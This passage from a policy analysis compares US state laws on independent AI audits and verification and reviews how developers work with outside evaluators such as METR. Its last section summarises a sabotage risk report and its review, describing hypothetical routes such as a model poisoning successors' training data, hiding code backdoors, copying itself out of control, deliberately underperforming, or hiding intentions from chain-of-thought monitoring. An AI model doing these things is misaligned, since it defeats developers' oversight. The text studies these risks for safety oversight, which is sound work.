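The memo compares verification to a financial audit, but financial auditors apply accounting standards that their clients did not write, while a verifier would mostly apply the developer's own framework. Gounardes addressed this in a companion bill, S 10456, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would have DIGIT set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The verification bill has not left committee, and he would have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the two-year session ends with 2026.

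## Illinois's SB 315: a yearly audit by an independent third party

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, is the first US state law to require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, a kind of requirement that California and New York dropped. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act and its own framework. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether the framework is adequate or whether the risk estimates behind it are sound.

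### Who needs an audit, and when

Section 10(d) of the act requires large frontier developers to "annually retain" a third party to audit them. Illinois defines these developers by the same compute and revenue thresholds as California. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company that hires its first auditor in December 2028 could argue that it has complied, and the public might not see the report until well into 2029.

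The audit isn't tied to a model's release either. If the developer in the biological example releases its model in February 2028, people could be using it for a year or more before an auditor examines how the company decided to release it. The act never requires developers to prove that their models are safe, though PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) says that it makes companies "prove their systems are safe" before release.

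### Who can be the auditor

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the audit's result.

The act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares surely counts, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract does, even though such a contract gives a firm a reason to keep its client happy. The act also doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing a framework it helped write, or from auditing the same developer for ten years. Professional auditing standards may fill some of these gaps, and the auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

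The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has hired such experts could qualify without having tested a model. The act doesn't clearly require those experts to work on the audit.

Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from financial auditing, which has detailed standards. For AI, the only generally recognised risk management framework is a voluntary one that the National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2023, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). SB 315 does not direct any state agency to write standards or approve auditors, whereas California is setting up a registry of AI auditors.

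### What the auditor sees and reports

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. In the biological example, these materials should include the uplift study, the records of the safeguard tests and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The auditor would rarely need to use the model.

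To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and even note-taking. These restrictions make sense for a document that explains how to get past the safeguards. But if a developer treated every document this way, the audit would be slow and the auditor would have trouble backing up its findings later.

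The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 and explain any material deviations, but may leave out minor ones. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, and name the people involved. The lead auditor signs it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The act gives officials only a redacted version, even on request, although Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, a law firm's client alert, says the state receives the full report. The developer makes the redactions itself, but it must describe and justify them as far as it safely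 can.

The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The attorney general could probably obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit.

An auditor who finds a serious danger outside the audit's scope has no clear way to report it. The confidentiality terms may forbid telling the state, and the act's main whistleblower protections cover only the developer's employees. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect employees who disclose violations of the act. That might protect a junior auditor from retaliation by her own firm, but it wouldn't stop the developer from replacing the firm.

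### Does the auditor judge the risk estimate?

The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements about risk. It doesn't require the developer to keep risk below a set level or to estimate it well. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit doesn't cover them either.

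The law firm Akerman similarly says auditors determine whether developers "are actually adhering to their stated protocols". According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits confirm that companies comply with "their own standards".

Much of the clause closely resembles the one New York dropped, including the 90-day rule and the lead auditor's signature. But Illinois's act lacks the safeguards duty and deployment ban in New York's original bill, so the auditor has much less to check. Illinois also left out California's proposed test of whether the developer's promises were clear enough to verify.

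Section 17 gives some support for a broader reading. It lets a developer comply with SB 315 by following a federal law with equivalent requirements. One condition is that the federal law requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". This suggests that the drafters expected Illinois's own auditors to examine risk assessments. But Illinois's auditors don't cover incident reporting, so section 17 is at best a loose description of their work. Auditing an assessment can also mean just checking that the developer carried it out as promised.

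The review of internal controls leaves more room for judgement. An auditor could criticise a company for letting the team that wants to release a model also estimate its risk. This criticism would be useful, but the auditor would not be judging whether the estimate was right.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is the best basis for reviewing a company's risk estimate, because it is part of section 10. Like California's ban, it has a defence for reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor applying that defence to a published estimate would have to consider whether the estimate was reasonable, which is very close to a risk reviewer's job. But the defence matters only if the statement was materially false or misleading. An estimate that the company honestly presents as an estimate will seldom be either, and the act doesn't require the company to publish a number.

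So the auditor is a compliance auditor who may sometimes have to review a public claim about risk.

### An audit that a poor estimate would pass

Suppose the developer in the biological example promises in its framework to run an uplift study, test its safeguards and have a safety committee review the results. It also promises to release the model only if the added probability of a successful attack is below 1 in 500 a year.

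The developer runs the study. Its staff then spend an afternoon trying well-known tricks on the safeguards, which stop 90% of the attempts. They guess that 20 people a year would seriously try to use the model for an attack, and arrive at an estimate of 1 in 560. The committee approves the release.

The auditor reads the study, the test records, the calculation and the minutes. The company took every step it had promised, and its estimate is below its limit, so the auditor reports that the company substantially complied. But skilled attackers would have got past the safeguards half the time. Putting that rate into the calculation gives a probability of about 1 in 110, more than four times the limit. The auditor might well think an afternoon of testing was too little, but the act calls for recommendations only on how the developer can better ensure compliance.

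A different promise or public statement could lead to a different finding.

| What the developer wrote | What its records show | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| "We test our safeguards before release" | Staff tried well-known tricks for an afternoon | Complied |
| "Outside experts will attack our safeguards for 20 days" | No outside expert tested them | Material deviation |
| "Our safeguards stop 90% of attempts" | The company's own later test found 50% | Probably a misleading statement |
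| "We estimate the risk at 1 in 560 a year" | Staff guessed the number of attackers | Complied, unless the company presented the guess as well supported |

The second and third rows show why the audit is still worth having. Under SB 53, a broken promise about outside testing may never be discovered. In Illinois, an auditor with access to the company's records will check for one every year and publish the result. If the company uses the same framework in California, California's attorney general can also read the report and act on it.

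The audit gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague, though New York's stricter wording may limit this if they use one framework for all three states.

A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Hiring an auditor that isn't independent or competent would arguably count as failing to have the audit done. The act sets no penalty for auditors who do poor work, whereas California's deleted clause would have penalized auditors who broke its rules.

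### Who wanted the audit

Illinois lawmakers had other bills to choose from in the same session. Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* combined audits of large frontier developers with rules on chatbots and children. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Bill Cunningham in February, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

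According to Digital Policy Alert, the Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026, after four floor amendments, and the General Assembly adopted it on 29 May. Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but were unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

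Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said it would formalise several measures that leading labs already take voluntarily (ChatAI, *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*). Jamie Radice, an OpenAI spokesperson, said it set clear expectations for safety, accountability and incident reporting.

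OpenAI also has a strategic reason for its support. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI sees the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". A company that already follows its own framework has little to fear from an audit that checks whether it does. The endorsements are therefore little evidence of whether either company would accept outsiders challenging its risk estimates.

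Safety groups argued that companies' own assurances were not enough. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, complained that AI companies "grade their own homework", according to the website Anintent. The Transparency Coalition, which offered input on the bill's language, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check companies' finances. It says those firms stake their reputations on their work, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. But the example also shows that the risk to a firm's reputation does not always prevent bad audits, since Andersen approved the books anyway.

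### The objections

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says the bill faced a "fierce tech lobby" that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. Most of the public objections are to state regulation of AI in general, and several predate the bill.

Some critics object that each state adds its own rules. Dearie warns in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* that states acting without coordination would create complexity and uncertainty. He is president of the Center for American Entrepreneurship, which has Meta as one of its corporate advisers. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse lawmakers in four states, including Illinois, of trying to impose their will on the rest of the country.

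Lawyers disagree about how much SB 315 adds to this problem. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see it as part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the Illinois, California and New York laws similar enough to form a national compliance standard in practice. The complaint is weak for now when applied to the audit, because only Illinois requires one and nothing in the other two laws conflicts with it. The companies would have a much better case if five states each required a different audit.

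Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) raised a constitutional objection in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The dormant Commerce Clause doctrine bars states from placing excessive burdens on commerce between states. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that many state AI bills, such as those in California and New York, risked violating this doctrine because their costs in other states far outweighed their local benefits.

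They were writing before SB 315, but their argument applies to an audit at least as well as to a disclosure rule, since most of the work would take place outside Illinois. Illinois could reply that a mass-casualty attack would harm its residents too, and that an annual audit is a small expense for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. No company appears to have sued over the audit by early December 2026. The audit duty is still more than a year away, and two of the companies it would affect most have endorsed it.

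John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three states' laws and defends their general approach. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and because transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. Both points support Illinois's audit. The audit clause doesn't prescribe technical measures that could become outdated, and companies are more likely to keep commitments that someone checks. But Bailey's first point also counts against the minimum standards that would let an auditor fault a weak framework.

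### Could federal law remove the audit?

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. It helped roll back or narrow legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas but did not stop California, New York or Illinois, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). State lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Fortune (2026), and Republicans were among the sponsors.

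Congress could do more than the president because a federal statute can override state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would turn the three states' approach into federal law. The audit would be an obvious concession in negotiations over such a bill, since only Illinois requires one.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), a Cato Institute response to Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed federal framework, argues that any federal law should replace the states' rules, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), written after the November elections, notes that many members of the new Congress want strict regulation but that President Trump could veto it. A compromise might therefore be weaker than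 SB 315.

Such a compromise would remove Illinois's audit requirement only if it overrode state law. If it left state law alone, section 17 would apply, and a developer could use the federal rules to satisfy SB 315 only if those rules required independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's.

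## California's SB 813 and AB 1405: who may act as an AI auditor

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors but don't require any company to hire them. Illinois, by contrast, requires an audit but has no state body to approve the auditors.

Both laws cover all kinds of AI, not just frontier models. SB 813 lets a state agency recognise organisations that are good at assessing AI risk. AB 1405 will require anyone who sells certain compliance audits of AI to join a public registry.

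### SB 813: designating expert organisations

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines an *independent verification organization* (IVO) as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated for its "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". This definition comes closer to describing a risk reviewer than anything in SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's audit clause.

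By 1 January 2028, the agency must set the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. In the bill's text, this deadline applies only to the rules, so the first IVO may come later. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, instead reports that the agency must certify organisations by that date.

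Applicants must show competence and list the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest, and are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO can charge those companies market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

Much of SB 813's language on independence matches the EU Code's. But the Code also rules out financial dependence, while SB 813 requires only that financial relationships do not affect an IVO's judgement. An organisation that earns most of its income from one developer might therefore qualify under SB 813 but not under the Code.

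The suspension procedures must take account of misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, failures to follow appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. They must also cover cybersecurity lapses, which matter because an IVO might hold sensitive material, such as instructions for getting past a model's safeguards.

The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Each IVO must submit a yearly report on its methods and relevant changes to its governance and funding. The report doesn't have to include what the IVO found about any model.

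SB 813 does not fully settle whether an IVO must also be a compliance auditor. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts audits of controls needed "for compliance with state law". But under another clause, IVOs do not have to conduct compliance audits to register. CIO Dive describes the law as dealing with assessments of compliance. The law probably allows a group of biologists who only assess risk to become an IVO, since the agency designates IVOs for their expertise in risk. The agency could confirm this in its application rules.

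### AB 1405: the registry

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open an online AI Auditor Registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, no one may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered AI audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law.

To register, auditors pay a fee and list their certifications and the California laws they audit against. They also submit a standard operating procedure that cites the standards they use and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. AB 1405 requires no exam or minimum qualification, so registration is weak evidence of an auditor's skill. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

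The rules on how auditors behave are more demanding:

- An auditor may not take a job if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a process it designed for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
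- The people doing the audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on it.
- Together, they must have the expertise that the audit needs.

The ban on auditing one's own work has no counterpart in Illinois's act. The rule on jobs is weaker than in an earlier version of the bill, which barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, which gives her a reason not to upset a possible employer.

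The auditor gives the client a report on the results, any deficiencies, and whether the client followed the internal safety protocols within the audit's scope. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor. AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor or the client to publish the report or send it to the state, so the client could keep an unfavorable report private.

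Licensed accountants and accounting firms can follow their profession's standards instead of the rules on independence and most of the rules on reports. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. The agency can investigate complaints about other auditors, remove them from the registry after giving them a chance to fix the problem, and refer cases to the attorney general.

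An auditor also may not stop its employees from telling the attorney general that it has broken these rules, or retaliate against them if they do. This protects a junior employee who reports her own firm for hiding a conflict of interest, but not one who reports a danger she found at a client.

### Does either law oblige a developer to be assessed?

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires AI audits. SB 813 states that no one has to engage an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California. AB 1405 has no such clause, but its duties fall on auditors and the state. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis of an early version of AB 1405 also found that the bill did not mandate audits.

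The final version of AB 1405 makes only registration mandatory, not audits, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce also objected to AB 1405 as a mandatory auditing regime that had come too early. The complaint about timing is fair, since auditors have few agreed standards for AI.

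A developer can still bind itself by promising in its SB 53 framework to have an IVO review its risk assessment every year. If it promises a yearly compliance audit instead, it will have to use a registered auditor starting in 2029.

### Would an external evaluator have to register?

AB 1405 probably won't require an external evaluator who tests a model before release to register. The bill defines an "AI auditor" as anyone who "assesses an AI system or model on behalf of a third party", which seems to include an evaluator working for a developer. But only covered AI audits require registration, and those assess a company's controls, processes and systems, not what its model can do.

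In the biological example, the answer depends on the task.

| What the outsider does | Is it a covered AI audit? |
|---|---|
| Runs an uplift study on the model | Probably not |
| Attacks the safeguards to see how often they fail | Debatable |
| Judges whether 20 attackers a year is realistic | Probably not |
| Checks whether the company ran the tests it promised | Yes |

Testing the safeguards is the hardest case. A filter that blocks dangerous questions is a system the company has put in place for its model. If the company promises that filter in its framework, it needs the filter to comply with SB 53. Someone hired to attack the filter is therefore arguably assessing a system "necessary for compliance with state law". But an audit ordinarily means checking something against a standard, which a red team trying to break a filter isn't doing. The agency can adopt regulations, and settling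 this question before 2029 would help evaluators.

Registration would not be a great burden for an established testing organisation, but it might put off a university biologist who does one study a year. AB 1405 has no express penalty for people who audit without registering, so the attorney general might have to rely on California's general law against unlawful business practices.

The definition of a covered AI audit also leaves unclear whether a firm that checks a developer's compliance with Illinois's SB 315 must register under AB 1405. "State law" in AB 1405 presumably means California law, because auditors must list the California laws they work under. But the developer may use the same framework in California, and the same controls may be necessary for compliance in both states, so a careful firm would probably register.

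### What does an IVO's finding change?

An IVO's finding doesn't directly change a developer's duties under SB 53. A good finding doesn't excuse the developer from any of them, and a bad one doesn't require it to delay a release or revise its risk estimate.

SB 813 has one provision on lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court would probably have considered such an audit anyway. The provision doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO or the company to have done well in the audit.

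A finding can still matter as evidence. Suppose an IVO tells the developer in the biological example that its safeguards stop only half of skilled attackers, and that the added probability of an attack is therefore about 1 in 110 a year, not 1 in 560. If the developer keeps telling the public that its safeguards stop 90%, it will have trouble arguing that it did so in good faith. If its framework allows a release only when the risk is below 1 in 500, the attorney general could argue that the developer broke its own rule. After an attack, victims could cite the finding as evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

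A cautious company might choose not to hire an IVO, because doing so would create a record that could be used against the company, and SB 813 offers little in return.

### The protection that SB 813 first offered

The bill originally offered companies much more. In the early version described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. Each would have needed a plan for serious risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control.

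If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer would have had a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, meaning that the court would have assumed the developer had been careful unless the person suing produced enough evidence to the contrary.

The best argument for this offer is that it gave companies a reason to accept outside assessment without a mandate. Developers would have weighed the cost of certification against that of future lawsuits, and many would probably have volunteered. Private bodies could also have updated their requirements faster than a legislature can. McNerney argued similarly about a later version of the bill, saying that independent experts can "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". The protection was also limited, because a victim could still win by showing that the developer had been careless.

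The offer, however, would have encouraged companies to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers to be lenient to win customers. Under the early bill, the attorney general would have addressed this by setting minimum requirements and conflict-of-interest rules. These would have worked only if the attorney general's staff could tell a good risk assessment from a bad one. Because the science of evaluation is still immature, a certificate might have protected a developer whose risk estimate was five times too low.

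The protection was also poorly suited to catastrophic risk. A biological attack that killed 1,000 people could lead to claims larger than a developer could pay, so limiting liability for it might not change the developer's incentives much. The presumption would probably have mattered more in ordinary injury cases, where the victim would have had to rebut it without seeing the evidence behind the certificate. Even there, its effect is uncertain, because someone suing for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless.

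On balance, lawmakers were right to drop the presumption while nobody could say what a certificate would be worth. But they didn't give developers another reason to use an IVO.

### How the bill narrowed

By 5 January 2026, McNerney had amended the bill to create a state commission that would designate IVOs, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The amended bill no longer included the presumption. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7.

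The June version, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have had the commission write minimum standards for compliance with state law and advanced standards for safety well beyond it. Committee staff called the IVOs "effectively super-auditors". To qualify, an IVO would have had to be able to verify that a system's risk was appropriate, given the likelihood and severity of possible harms.

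An assessor applying that test to the biological example would have had to decide whether 1 in 560 was a sound estimate and whether the risk was acceptable. The final law has no such test and no commission. It requires the agency to consider whether an IVO can assess risks, but not whether the IVO can judge what level of risk is appropriate. The agency identifies existing standards instead of writing its own.

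Technology trade associations opposed the June version. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, still opposed both bills when Newsom signed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The group objected that California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly meets this objection by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable, and to accept audits that companies have already undergone for similar requirements. OpenAI supported both bills and called for mandatory national safety requirements.

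Virginia approved its own framework for independent verification organizations, HB 797, on 8 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), but Newsom's office later described the California laws as first-in-the-nation safeguards.

Anthropic asked for much more than either California law provides. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified third parties to test models above a compute threshold for four kinds of risk, and for the government to block models that do not meet high safety standards. The company's accompanying proposal, which the committee's analysis quotes, would require developers to engage independent evaluators regularly. The evaluators would read the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models, and question the developer about the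 likelihood of catastrophe.

The evaluators would then publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the developer's overall assessment of each risk. The proposal would therefore mandate risk review, which no law in this comparison does. In the biological example, the evaluators could say publicly that 1 in 110 was a better estimate than 1 in 560. The proposal is also better evidence that Anthropic would accept outsiders challenging its estimates than the company's support for Illinois's audit is.

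### The Assure Act

AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, is the next attempt to make outside assessment mandatory in California. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026, with two AI safety groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, as co-sponsors. Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

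The bill would require risk assessments before internal use and release, and would place state-assigned "embedded evaluators" inside large frontier developers. These evaluators could raise questions while a company's staff were still deciding how many attackers to expect, long before a yearly auditor or a reader of the transparency report could.

Bauer-Kahan's summary calls the arrangement "independent oversight". It does not specify whether the evaluators would test models, check compliance or review risk estimates, or what would happen if they disagreed with the company. It also does not mention IVOs, though they would be obvious candidates for the work because the state would already have designated them for their expertise in risk.

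AB 1 would also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. The definition would cover loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it. The bill would strengthen whistleblower protections too.

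AB 1 is still a proposal. Both houses would have to pass it, and because Newsom leaves office in January 2027, his successor would decide whether to sign or veto it.

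## What developers and outside assessors have done in practice

Some developers already give outsiders the kind of inside access that AB 1 would require, but only by invitation and on terms the developers help set. The fullest public record covers Anthropic's work with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of frontier models. METR has tested Anthropic's models before release as an external evaluator and, as a risk reviewer, has judged the company's written arguments that the risks from its models are low.

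### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions but argues that it can't publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show the information to evaluators and have them publish their evidence and conclusions.

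METR already had access when Anthropic published the post, and Anthropic states without qualification that METR "will publish the results of its risk assessments". SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture are also working as evaluators. Anthropic is only in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models and should neither hold equity in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially or operationally.

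Anthropic also says it has joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Signatories promise to work with independent outside "auditors or evaluators". Because either is enough, a company could keep the pledge by hiring a compliance auditor and never letting anyone question its risk estimates.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, and a news post is not a framework. If Anthropic ended METR's access next year, California's attorney general would probably have no case unless the framework also promised that access.

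### Who tested the latest models

Developers report many outside tests in *system cards*, the long documents they publish with new models to explain how the models were built and tested. One of the better documented recent tests is METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. METR (2026) examined how far the model could automate AI research. Its staff had API access to an early version, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, and an interview with a researcher. They recorded their observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release.

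METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on what Anthropic had told it and on the model's strong performance in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

METR worked without pay. Its staff drafted the summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text for the system card. The approval gives some assurance, since METR could presumably have withheld it, but readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

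Anthropic's other recent cards summarise outside tests more briefly.

| Model | Outside tester | Subject | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | Automating AI research | Consistent with Anthropic's view that the model is well below its human engineers | Anthropic |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks on simulated networks | Together with Anthropic's own tests, put the model above Opus 4.8 and below Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
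| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | Automating AI research | Consistent with Anthropic's rating of the risk as low | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | Automating AI research | Clearly stronger than Fable 5.1, but probably unable to automate the work fully | METR |

Saying that a result is "consistent with" low risk is a weak claim, because a model's failure at a hard research task may be just as consistent with moderate risk. Outside results are more useful when the tester explains which findings would have contradicted the developer.

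The UK institute, a government body, also tested Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's detailed review of the system card, lists the institute's work under alignment, or whether a model pursues the goals its developer intends.

Anthropic's summaries cite outsiders for only some judgements. In June, the company decided that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The summary cites METR's testing on AI research, where Anthropic was more confident, but no outside test for the weapons judgement.

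The card for Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise that resembles the uplift study in the biological example. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earths. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in time without the model. But no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

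Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the weapons threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear how high the numbers would have to be to cross it. Without that information, an outsider cannot check the decision, even after checking every figure in the exercise.

Even a good test of Mythos 5.2 does not assess the safeguards on Fable 5.2, the public version. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong added safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. METR's finding about research ability should therefore apply to both, but it does not show how many would-be attackers Fable's filters stop.

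METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders attacked an important kind of safeguard, the systems that monitor AI agents inside a company for misbehaviour. In March, a METR employee reported on three weeks of attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on three weeks of attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises revealed novel vulnerabilities. This is strong evidence for outside testing of safeguards, because the companies depend on these systems and had strong reasons to find the weaknesses first.

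The same list includes summaries of METR's pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

### METR's first review of a risk argument

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of sabotage. The report defined sabotage as a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to review the argument and published the review alongside the report.

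No law required either document. SB 53 had not yet taken effect. The EU Code had, but it does not require outsiders to review risk estimates. Bowman and colleagues describe the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on under its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The report considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model might poison the training data of its successors, hide a backdoor in code, or copy itself out of the company's control. Anthropic made three general claims against all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks; it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

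According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff had access from 20 August to an unredacted draft of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of raw data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. They could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel and had permission to talk to Apollo Research, another outside tester, about what it had observed in an early version of the model.

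METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on. For instance, it asked the company to confirm that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, and that METR knew of every surprising ability the model had. Anthropic completed the checklist, but its answers are not public. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

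The most valuable result came from a question about training. A developer can read a model's chain of thought to look for bad intentions, but if training penalises the model for writing them down, it may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

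Anthropic discovered this without running a new test, by rechecking its own records because a reviewer had asked about an assumption the argument depended on. In the biological example, a reviewer might similarly ask where the 90% figure for the safeguards came from and learn that the developer had tested them only against well-known tricks.

### Where METR disagreed

METR graded its objections by severity. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After both sides made revisions, the review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. METR graded none of these as critical, meaning likely to affect the report's main conclusion.

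Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 could conceal a dangerous motive, because it would have to devise its strategy without writing down any reasoning. METR objected that concealment might come to the model intuitively, or that training might have instilled it, in which case there would be no strategy to write down.

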